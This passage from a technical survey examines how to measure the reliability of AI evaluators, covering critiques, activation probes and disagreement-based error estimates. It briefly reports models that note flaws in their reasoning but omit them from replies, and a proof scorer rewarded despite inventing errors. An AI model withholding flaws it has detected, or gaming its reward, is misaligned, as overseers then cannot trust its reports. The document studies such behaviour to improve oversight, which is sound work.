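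*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such comparison here. Models judged 888 university-level mathematics proofs, and experts had marked the errors in the flawed ones. Another model, which agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, checked whether the reasons for each verdict were sound. Across eleven model versions, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the reasons were sound.

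| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 18.2% of the invalid proofs without giving sound reasons. Excessive strictness may explain many of these rejections, because the model also rejected 21.1% of the valid proofs, nearly always over minor matters. If it rejected invalid proofs at that same rate when it missed the real error, strictness would account for about 9.5 of the 18.2 points. For Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely rejected valid proofs, the same calculation explains 2.3 of 2.9 points. The remainder could come from detecting errors without being able to explain them, from explanations that were only partly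 right, or from flawed proofs containing more for a strict judge to object to.

These figures show that judging an evaluator by its verdicts alone can make it look better at finding errors than it is. They do not show what a trained discriminator would add, because the verdict and the reasons came from the same reply.

The comparison also depends on how critiques are scored. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a cited document has been replaced. It counts a fault as caught only if the judge's critique names the right document and says that it was replaced. A critique that only objects to the document's content gets no credit. Counting any complaint would inflate the critic's score and understate the discriminator's lead.

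### Training one ability without the other

Training experiments show that discrimination and critique can improve separately. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to score proofs, rewarding it for matching experts' scores. The reward did not depend on the model's explanation, so it could receive the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly while inventing errors. They then added a reward from a second model that checked whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. The average quality of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores' accuracy stayed the same.

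This suggests that better critiques can narrow the gap without reducing discrimination. But the improvement may be overstated, because the same model measured explanation quality and supplied the training reward.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem. It rewarded a critic when another model used its feedback to produce a correct answer. The feedback became more helpful, but the critic did not get consistently better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became too reluctant or too eager to suggest changes, and its judgement improved on either correct or incorrect answers while getting worse on the other kind.

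Xi and colleagues solved this by first training the critic to judge correctness, then training it to give useful feedback while still rewarding correct judgements. On a set of mathematics problems, a small model trained this way judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for the best alternative. After revision, 48.6% of the answers were correct, compared with 46.1%. The improvement in discrimination was much larger than the improvement in the final answers, so measuring the critic only by how much its feedback helped would have missed most of the difference.

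### Flaws that appear only in the reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, researchers can also look for unreported flaws by comparing its reasoning with its final reply. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions with missing, contradictory or unclear information, usually accompanied by images. On average, five models pointed out the problem in their reasoning 47% of the time, but in their final replies only 28% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out of its replies 28% of the problems it had identified in its reasoning, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision left out 68%. In *RPCBench* (2026), which uses recommendation requests based on false premises, 6,625 of 31,172 responses identified the false premise in the reasoning but not in the answer.

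Neither test asked the models to look for errors, so an evaluator told to report every flaw would probably leave out fewer. The results still show that a model can detect an error without reporting it. Reading the model's reasoning will not reveal every such case either. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes planted in their reasoning and reached the right answer without mentioning the mistakes.

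A team that finds a gap between its discriminator and its evaluator's critiques should also check the evaluator's reasoning, if it is available. If the flaws appear there, clearer instructions about what to report may be enough. If they don't, the team may need to change how the evaluator is trained, or use the discriminator's score to decide which answers need a closer look.

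## Comparing verdicts with the evaluator's internal activations

A probe uses the evaluator's internal activations, so unlike a critique, it doesn't rely on what the evaluator writes. *Opening LLM Judges*, by Sourabrata Mukherjee and Sunayana Sitaram of Microsoft Research, is the largest comparison between probes and verdicts. The very large gap described earlier comes from one unusual benchmark in this study, LLMBar, and depends heavily on how Zeng and colleagues made its cases.

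### How LLMBar misleads judges

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer tends to look better.

The largest adversarial group has 134 pairs of answers, each based on two similar instructions. The correct answer is a reply to the first instruction by a weak model, LLaMA-7B. The wrong answer is a reply to the second instruction by a stronger model or a person, so it usually reads well but doesn't follow the first instruction.

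Zeng and colleagues then collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT-based judges, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts who labelled a sample of 60 adversarial pairs agreed on 57.

The benchmark contains only pairs that one model had already judged incorrectly, so low scores are partly a result of how the pairs were selected. Not every judge scores low, however. With the best prompt, GPT-4 was right on 82.8% of the adversarial pairs in 2023.

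### What the probes recovered

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges, ranging from 360 million to tens of billions of parameters. On the adversarial pairs, 72% of the judges did worse than chance. Averaging over both answer orders exposed more of the judges' preference for longer answers and lowered mean accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe. The lens probe applies the model's final output step to the activations at every layer, which gives a provisional verdict for each layer. It then learns how much weight to give each layer's verdict. For a judge with 24 billion parameters, it fits only 41 numbers. The activation probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers.

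| Method | Accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs |
|---|---|
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Activation probe | 84.6% |
| Activation probe, nine surface features removed | 68.6% |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Both probes were trained on human labels for the same benchmark, so the study shows what someone with labels can recover from a judge's activations. It does not show how to estimate reliability without human ground truth, and Mukherjee and Sitaram describe the labels as a noisy target.

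### Did the probes just learn to prefer short answers?

Length could account for most of the activation probe's 39-point lead over the verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this in two ways. First, they used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probe. Its accuracy fell to 68.6%, but this was still well above the shuffled-label control, which the probe beat for all 50 judges. Second, they selected pairs in which length was balanced. On these, a probe was right 68.4% of the time and the averaged verdict 48.2%.

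These controls reduce the probe's lead over the verdicts to about 23 points. The true lead could be larger, because controlling for length can also remove real information about quality that varies with length. It could also be smaller if the probe used surface cues beyond the nine controlled for.

LLMBar contains an obvious candidate for such a cue. In the 134 pairs based on similar instructions, LLaMA-7B always wrote the right answer and a stronger writer the wrong one. A probe that recognised LLaMA-7B's writing could get all 134 right without reading the instruction. If it guessed on the other 185 pairs, its overall accuracy would be

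(134 + 185/2) / 319 = 71%

This is slightly above the 68.6% that remained after the surface controls. Removing formatting and word-level features probably weakens the cue, but nobody has shown that doing so eliminates the cue.

Maiya and colleagues avoided this problem by training probes only on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and testing them on the adversarial ones, so the probes could not learn that the worse-looking answer was usually right. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probes and the prompted verdicts were both less accurate on the adversarial pairs, but the probes' accuracy fell less on all but one of the subsets. This is better evidence of unused knowledge than the much larger gap in the 2026 study, where the training and test pairs shared the same bias.

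Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes did not transfer well between benchmarks. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2, and one trained on several datasets together gained only 3 points on a dataset outside its training data. Probes that detected answer quality in general should transfer better, so much of what these probes learned was probably specific to each benchmark.

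### Where the gain appears

Across eight benchmarks of human-labelled pairs, the lens probe was on average 11.7 points more accurate than the raw verdict. The gain was positive in all 21 model families, so it does not depend on a few unusual judges. Compared with verdicts averaged over both orders of each pair, which require no labels, the mean gain was about 7 points.

| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Averaged verdict | Lens probe | Gain over raw verdict (points) | Gain over averaged verdict (points) |
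|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 22 | 16 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 28 | 30 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 18 | 5 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 11 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 6 | 1 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 2 | −1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 6 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 1 | −2 |

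The first column of figures shows what Mukherjee and Sitaram call the surface-confound score. To compute it, they train a classifier using only the lengths of the two answers and measure how often it predicts the human label. The score requires some labelled cases but no access to the judge's activations. Its rank correlation with the probe's gain over the raw verdict was 0.90, and stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one benchmark. The judges' accuracy predicted the gain much less well, with a correlation of 0.21. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a probe is worth training when the score is above about 75%.

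The researchers interpret the correlation as a sign that length bias corrupts the verdict while the model still contains better information. But a probe that had only learned the length cue would also gain most where length predicts the label, so the correlation does not help decide between the two explanations. The RewardBench 2 results seem to fit the length-cue explanation better. The length-only classifier beat both probes there, and after the researchers removed the surface features, a probe did only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels.

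The bottom of the table matters more for estimating reliability. On JudgeBench, the verdict and the probe were each right about 54% of the time, so the gap between them is close to zero even though the judges are barely better than chance. Fine-tuning four judges with LoRA on 256 labels did not help on JudgeBench either, although the same number of labels raised accuracy on LLMBar from 43.7% to 88.1%. The judges may lack the knowledge that JudgeBench requires, or may need to reason in writing to apply it.

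A judge's probe accuracy is also a poor guide to how good its verdicts are. When Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked the 50 judges by each measure, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.55, and only 0.20 on LLMBar. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the judge with the best probe was not the one with the best verdicts.

### Changing the activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges as they ran, deleting directions that corresponded to answer length. The measured length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past zero, but the verdicts agreed with the human labels no more often than before. If length bias had been hiding the judges' better knowledge, removing it should have improved their verdicts.

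This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which the judge computes a good verdict internally and length bias then overrides it. Either the better information never reaches the output, or the judge could not have used much of what the probe detected, and the experiment does not show which.

To locate parts of the process that produces a verdict, the researchers also ran each pair of answers in both orders, copied the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the verdict flipped. In the median judge, copying began to flip the verdict 58% of the way through the network. Applying the model's own output step to the activations didn't reveal the final verdict until about 91% of the way through. A layer can therefore affect the verdict before the verdict can be read from its activations with this simple method.

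Position bias was easier to trace. Switching off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also halved the bias on others. Direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut that estimates each component's direct contribution to the output, can be a misleading way to find such components. Its rankings correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of disabling components, because most of the effect passed through later parts of the network.

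Mukherjee and Sitaram provide evidence that a probe can predict the label from a judge's activations and that changing the activations changes the verdict. They say they have not established that the judge uses the information the probe found. They found almost no relation between how early an edit could flip a judge's verdict and how much the probe gained.

### Probes that agree with people more than people do

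On MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers, the activation probe matched the human label 75.6% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 64.6% of the time. This gap does not show that the probe is a better judge than a person, because the rate at which two people agree does not limit how accurate a probe can be.

Suppose each annotator is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

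agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 64.6% gives *a* ≈ 0.77. If the benchmark's labels came from one such annotator, a perfect judge would match them about 77% of the time, so a good judge could reach 75.6%. Majority-vote labels would be more accurate, which would raise the 77% limit.

The probe predicts this set of labels better than another person would, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it identifies better answers, because it could have learned these annotators' tastes. On MT-Bench, length alone predicts 62% of the labels. If the annotators often prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a probe can match them more often by scoring longer answers higher.

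The comparison also depends on how researchers count agreement. Maiya and colleagues' probes reached an F1 of about 0.8 on MT-Bench, and they cite a human agreement rate of 80% for the same dataset.

### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge that scores a single answer against a rubric has no second answer to compare it with on length or position. Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes would have no advantage in this setting, and tested this on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages. The correlations with the human scores were −0.006 and 0.013 for the judges' own scores, and 0.017 and −0.053 for the probes' scores.

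This matches their prediction but is weak support for it. Each set had only 80 scored answers, so the probes had little training data. More importantly, the judges' scores were unrelated to the human ones. If a judge cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, a probe will fail whether or not surface cues are present.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) got a different result on 1,600 news summaries in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers trained probes on expert ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values are systematic disagreement. The probes agreed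 with the experts more than the judges' own scores did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion, though the difference for relevance could be noise.

Fluency had by far the largest gap, but most of it seems to have come from how the judges used the scale. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, while the judges usually scored lower. The rubric penalised capitalisation errors and the summaries were all in lower case, so the judges may have been following their instructions more literally than the experts. The judges' rankings still correlated positively with the experts', with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

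Haldar and colleagues checked this by fitting a second classifier to the expert ratings, using only the judge's output probabilities.

| Agreement with experts on fluency | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own score | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Output probabilities, fitted to expert ratings | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Probe on activations | 0.558 | 0.600 |

Learning the experts' scale without access to the activations closed 82% of the gap for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. This is the threshold problem again, with five levels instead of two. Only the remaining difference of about 0.2 could reflect information that the output lacked. Simple text statistics reached at most 0.138, so obvious surface features don't explain this difference. But the training and test sets included summaries by the same 16 systems, and the system's identity explained up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, so the probe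 may have learned to recognise some of the systems.

### Knowledge as correctly ranked pairs

Factual questions avoid the problem of taste because their answers don't depend on what the labeller likes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used them to test whether models hold more knowledge than they express. For each question, they take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and define the model's knowledge as

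K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output. An internal score can use activations, and Gekhman and colleagues got theirs from a linear probe. If the internal score gives a higher K than any external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is easy to get wrong. Gemma 2 9B had six candidate answers, two of them correct, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

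| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

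When answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores above none, so K = 3/8. When the model judges each answer, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, so K = 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K = 1. However, it scores both below 0.5, so it would still reject them if used as an ordinary judge with that cut-off.

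K is close to an AUC calculated separately for each question, except that ties count for nothing.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and type of question. Its K was higher by 40% on average across the three models, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14%. The best external score was always the model's probability of judging the answer correct, which is also the score closest to an evaluator's own judgement.

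The labels required little human work. Another language model compared each sampled answer with the known one, and its judgments matched the researchers' checks more than 99% of the time. The researchers trained the probe on questions the model had answered correctly, using one right answer and one wrong answer for each, both written by the model. The right answers were the ones the model preferred, so the probe might have learned to recognise likely answers instead of correct ones. However, ranking the answers by the model's own probabilities, which measure likelihood directly, was less accurate than ranking them with the probe.

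This makes the study good evidence for unused knowledge, but the practical benefit was small. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, although the samples included a correct answer 44.3% of the time. Part of the problem was that the models often didn't produce the right answer in any sample. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first only after the researchers had added it by hand.

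### Probes without human labels

A probe fitted without human labels cannot learn the labellers' habits from them. Maiya and colleagues fitted probes of this kind to the same paired activations as their supervised ones. They subtracted the average for each choice and found the direction along which the remaining differences varied most. They expected this direction to track the model's judgment of which answer was better. Identifying which end of the direction means "better" requires information beyond this calculation.

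Across six datasets and four model families, these unsupervised probes beat prompted preferences in every case but one, a model with 500 million parameters. Within a family, a small model's probe almost always beat prompting a much larger model. The probes also transferred well between datasets. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probe fitted to any of the other datasets had an F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 at choosing the sensible ending to a short story. Probes trained on labels scored between 0.71 and 0.99 on the same test, depending on the training dataset.

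Surface cues in one benchmark or the tastes of one group of annotators can't easily explain this. But sometimes the most prominent difference between two answers is something other than quality. Maiya and colleagues cite work in which telling a model to play a role, such as a smart professor, substantially changed how well probes performed.

Shaik and colleagues avoided human labels by training probes to predict the judge's behaviour instead of the correct answer. The probes predicted which verdicts would change if the two answers swapped places, which can be checked by running the judge again. They had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.85 on JudgeBench, depending on the judge, and between 0.69 and 0.85 on MT-Bench without further training. The verdicts that flipped were no more accurate than chance, so the probes can help identify unreliable verdicts, but they cannot detect a judge that is consistently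 wrong.

### Telling the explanations apart

A gap between a probe and a verdict can have several causes at once, and each suggests a different check.

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| A surface cue in the benchmark | Does a simple rule, such as choosing the shorter answer, do nearly as well? Does the gap shrink on cases where the cue doesn't predict the label? |
| The labellers' habits or scale | Does the gap shrink when the labels come from other people or an answer key, or when the verdict gets the same labels to fit its scale? |
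| Unused knowledge | Does the gap survive these checks, and does the probe still do better on datasets it was not trained on? |

Much of the gap on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 fits the first row, and most of the fluency gap fits the second row. The factual questions and the unsupervised probes provide the best evidence for the third row. Their advantages over the models' own output are real, but they give no reason to expect a gap near 39 points on ordinary work.

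Even a gap that passes all these checks may be weak evidence about an evaluator that reasons before it answers. The main comparisons here took the verdict directly from the model's output probabilities, without written reasoning. In the logic task described earlier, reasoning alone closed the gap.

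## Turning disagreement into an accuracy estimate

The judgement gap compares the evaluator with the discriminator on labelled cases. Last night's code has no labels, but a team can still run both on it and count how often they disagree. A disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. However, the team knows roughly how often the discriminator errs because it tested the discriminator on held-out cases. Together, the disagreement rate and the discriminator's error rate give a range for the evaluator's error rate on last night's code and, with one more assumption, a single estimate.

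### The disagreement identity

Suppose every verdict is either "good" or "bad". If the evaluator and the discriminator disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Four rates describe the situation, each a share of all cases:

- *d*, the disagreement rate
- e_D, the discriminator's error rate
- e_J, the evaluator's error rate
- *b*, the rate of shared errors, which both get wrong

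The evaluator alone is wrong on e_J − b of the cases, and the discriminator alone on e_D − b. Those are the disagreements, so

d = (e_J − b) + (e_D − b)

e_J = d − e_D + 2b

The team can count *d* and has an estimate of e_D, but it cannot observe *b*, because a shared error looks like any other agreement.

There are limits on *b*, however. It can't be negative or larger than either error rate. Setting b = 0 gives e_J = d − e_D, and setting b = e_D gives e_J = d + e_D. If the discriminator errs more often than the two disagree, d − e_D is negative, and the evaluator must share at least some of those errors. The lowest possible value is then e_D − d. In general,

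|d − e_D| ≤ e_J ≤ d + e_D

A single estimate requires an assumption about *b*. The simplest is that the errors are independent, meaning that the evaluator is no more likely to be wrong when the discriminator is wrong. Then b = e_J × e_D, and

e_J = (d − e_D) / (1 − 2e_D)

For example, if e_D = 0.10 and d = 0.22, the estimate is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, with bounds of 0.12 and 0.32. The table shows what each of these values would mean for 1,000 cases.

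| | No shared errors | Independent errors | All discriminator errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the evaluator wrong | 120 | 135 | 220 |
| Only the discriminator wrong | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| Evaluator's error rate | 12% | 15% | 32% |

Every column has 220 disagreements and 100 discriminator errors, so the team cannot use its data to distinguish between them. The range extends 3 points below the estimate and 17 above it. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, as models with the same weights may well do, the evaluator is worse than the estimate suggests.

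Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) proved an equivalent identity for classifiers in general in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. They used the agreement rate as the estimate of accuracy, which would be 78% in the example. The identity implies that this estimate is exact when e_D = 2b, meaning that the evaluator shares half of the discriminator's errors. The agreement rate underestimates accuracy if the evaluator shares fewer of those errors and overestimates it if the evaluator shares more.

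They also covered verdicts with more than two options, such as scores from 1 to 5. Two models can then both be wrong and still disagree, so the identity becomes a range:

d − e_D + b ≤ e_J ≤ d − e_D + 2b

The bounds can be much wider than the actual errors. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier method based on a single second model estimated accuracy to within about 10 percentage points, even when the second model was wrong more than 60% of the time.

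### Separating good answers from bad

The independence formula can fail even when neither model's mistakes influence the other's. Suppose the evaluator and the discriminator are both lenient, and each approves 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. On 500 good and 500 bad answers, each makes 250 errors, 200 of them on bad answers. If their errors are independent among the good answers and among the bad ones, they share 5 errors on the good answers and 80 on the bad. Independence across all 1,000 cases would predict only about 63 shared errors. The two disagree 330 times, and the formula gives

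(0.33 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.50) = 16%

although the evaluator's true error rate is 25%. The identity still holds, but the assumption about *b* is wrong, because both models find the same group of answers difficult. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes the same objection to methods that give each classifier a single error rate. How often two classifiers agree depends on how accurate each is on each label.

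The remedy is to use the discriminator's sensitivity and specificity instead of its overall error rate. The first step is to estimate the base rate, or share of good answers, on the unlabelled work. The discriminator calls some bad answers good and some good answers bad, so the share it calls good is

share called good = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

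base rate = (share called good + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the discriminator's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and it labels 42% of the cases good, the base rate is (0.42 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.40.

The second step uses two more counts from the unlabelled cases. The evaluator calls 38% of them good, and both models call 29.4% good. Let *s* be the evaluator's sensitivity and *f* the share of bad answers it approves, which is 1 minus its specificity. If the errors are independent within each group,

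0.38 = 0.40s + 0.60f

0.294 = 0.40 × 0.9 × s + 0.60 × 0.1 × f = 0.36s + 0.06f

Subtracting a tenth of the first equation from the second removes *f* and leaves 0.256 = 0.32s, so s = 0.80. The first equation then gives f = 0.10. The evaluator therefore has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 86%.

In this case, the simpler formula also gives an error rate of 14%, because the discriminator is equally accurate on good and bad answers. The fuller version also shows that the evaluator is worse at recognising good answers than bad ones. If the share of good answers later rose to 90% and the evaluator's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, its overall accuracy would fall to 81%.

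Scoring the evaluator against the discriminator as if the discriminator were always right understates the evaluator's accuracy. The evaluator approves 70% of the answers the discriminator labels good and rejects 85% of those it labels bad, but its true rates for good and bad answers are each 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they assess a new test against an imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data from 261 patients who had both a cell test for precancerous changes and a biopsy. Scored against the biopsy, the cell test had a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.89. But earlier work had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 0.74 and its specificity at 0.91. Correcting for the biopsy's errors, with formulas equivalent to the two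 equations above, raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity to 0.89 and specificity to 0.96.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also found in simulations that, when the two tests made independent errors within each group, the correction worked well unless the base rate was below 10% or above 90%, where it could give impossible values. In one simulation with a base rate of 1%, the average estimated sensitivity was more than five trillion, because the formula was dividing by numbers close to zero. Evaluators often face such low base rates, since a capable model may produce very few bad answers. When the errors were substantially dependent, the correction failed at any base rate.

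### How sampling error affects the estimate

A team measures e_D on a limited number of held-out cases, so the measured rate may differ from the true rate by chance. Suppose the discriminator's true error rate in the first example were 13% instead of 10%. With the same 22% disagreement, the evaluator's estimated error rate would be 12% instead of 15%, because the discriminator's errors would account for more of the disagreements.

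Under independence, a small mistake in e_D changes the estimate in the opposite direction by

(1 − 2e_J) / (1 − 2e_D)

times its size. This is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 in the example. A mistake in *d* changes the estimate by 1 / (1 − 2e_D) times its size. Both factors grow without limit as the discriminator's accuracy approaches 50%. The table assumes an evaluator with a 15% error rate, independent errors, 400 held-out labelled cases and 10,000 unlabelled ones.

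| Discriminator's accuracy | Disagreement rate | Standard error of the evaluator's error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.5% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22.0% | 1.4 |
| 78% | 30.4% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 43.0% | 8.9 |
| 55% | 46.5% | 18 |
| 50% | 50.0% | No estimate |

A discriminator that guesses at random will disagree with an evaluator half the time, however accurate the evaluator is. The formula then becomes 0 / 0, and collecting more unlabelled cases won't help.

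With a 90% accurate discriminator, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 18%. The bounds on shared errors run from 12% to 32%. A team that reported only the first interval would omit most of its uncertainty.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same weakness, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J for judges grading answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3's answers, J was 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times larger.

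The same judge had a J of 0.38 on biology answers by another model, Qwen 2.5. Measuring a judge's rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's is therefore risky. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing rates made the better of two models look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. A discriminator's rates could also vary with the source of the answers.

Estimates of rare events are also fragile, even when J is high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. GPT-5.4 compared the comments, and on 164 labelled pairs it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 5% of a large unlabelled set similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, because most of those matches would be false alarms. With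 four errors on the labelled dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected figure would be 0.9%, and with two it would be 3.4%.

The study resampled the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times to reflect this uncertainty. Resampling cannot test whether the rates apply to the unlabelled pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that GPT-5.4 was as accurate on those pairs as on the labelled ones.

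### Correctness discriminators

Yao and Koller (2023) tested an early method for estimating accuracy with trained discriminators in *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*. They used it to estimate how accurate a parser would be on unfamiliar text. A parser turns a sentence into a formal structure, such as a database query. Each sentence had one correct output, so the labels were not in dispute.

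Each discriminator read a sentence and the parser's output and predicted whether the output was correct. The correct training examples came from the parser's own training data. For incorrect examples, Yao and Koller ran partly trained versions of the parser on the same sentences and collected the mistakes, so they didn't need to create errors artificially.

They trained five discriminators that differed only in their random starting points, then combined the verdicts in two ways. For the upper bound on accuracy, an output counted as correct if at least one discriminator accepted it. For the lower bound, all five had to accept it. They repeated the experiment with discriminators built from two small language models, T5 and RoBERTa. The true accuracy was within the bounds on 9 of 10 datasets with T5 and on 8 of 10 with RoBERTa. These are four of the ten:

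| Task | True accuracy | T5 bounds | RoBERTa bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences to logical forms | 91.4% | 90.2–92.1% | 90.2–92.3% |
| Questions to database queries | 22.9% | 22.4–36.1% | 23.4–35.3% |
| Parts of speech in artificial sentences | 85.7% | 86.2–87.9% | 86.1–87.6% |
| Sentence structure in news text | 37.6% | 24.6–64.2% | 5.8–68.8% |

Each of the three misses was about half a point. On the database queries, the parser's average confidence in its own outputs suggested an accuracy of 74%, which was more than 50 points too high. The midpoint of either pair of bounds was about 6 points too high. But on the news text the bounds were too wide to be much use, possibly because many of the outputs were too long for the discriminators to process well.

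Unlike the bounds from the disagreement identity, these bounds are not guaranteed to contain the true value. Their width depends on how much five similar discriminators differ, so a mistake that all five make will not widen them. In the table's part-of-speech result, for example, the narrow range excluded the true value for both types of discriminator.

Yao and Koller also did not correct for the discriminators' known error rates and instead counted the outputs that the discriminators accepted. This can work well when the wrongly accepted outputs roughly offset the wrongly rejected ones, as they did on part-of-speech tags for news text. A single T5 discriminator recognised 80% of the correct outputs and only 54% of the incorrect ones, yet the average estimate from all five discriminators was 65.6%, very close to the true 65.3%. If the parser had been right 90% of the time, a discriminator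 with those two rates would have accepted only about 77% of the parser's outputs.

When an evaluator has only two possible verdicts, the discriminator accepting a verdict is the same as agreeing with it. Estimating accuracy as the share of accepted verdicts therefore means using the agreement rate, which equals the evaluator's accuracy only when the evaluator is also wrong on half of the items the discriminator gets wrong.

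### What a small labelled set buys

Other methods correct an evaluator's scores with human labels. People label a few hundred answers from the task being evaluated, the evaluator grades those and thousands more, and the labelled answers show how far to adjust the result. These methods usually aim to estimate how many answers are good, but the same labels also measure the evaluator's reliability.

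Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the evaluator. In one of their examples, an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 approves 30% of the answers. About 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. Dividing the labels according to how often the evaluator makes each type of error can narrow the interval further.

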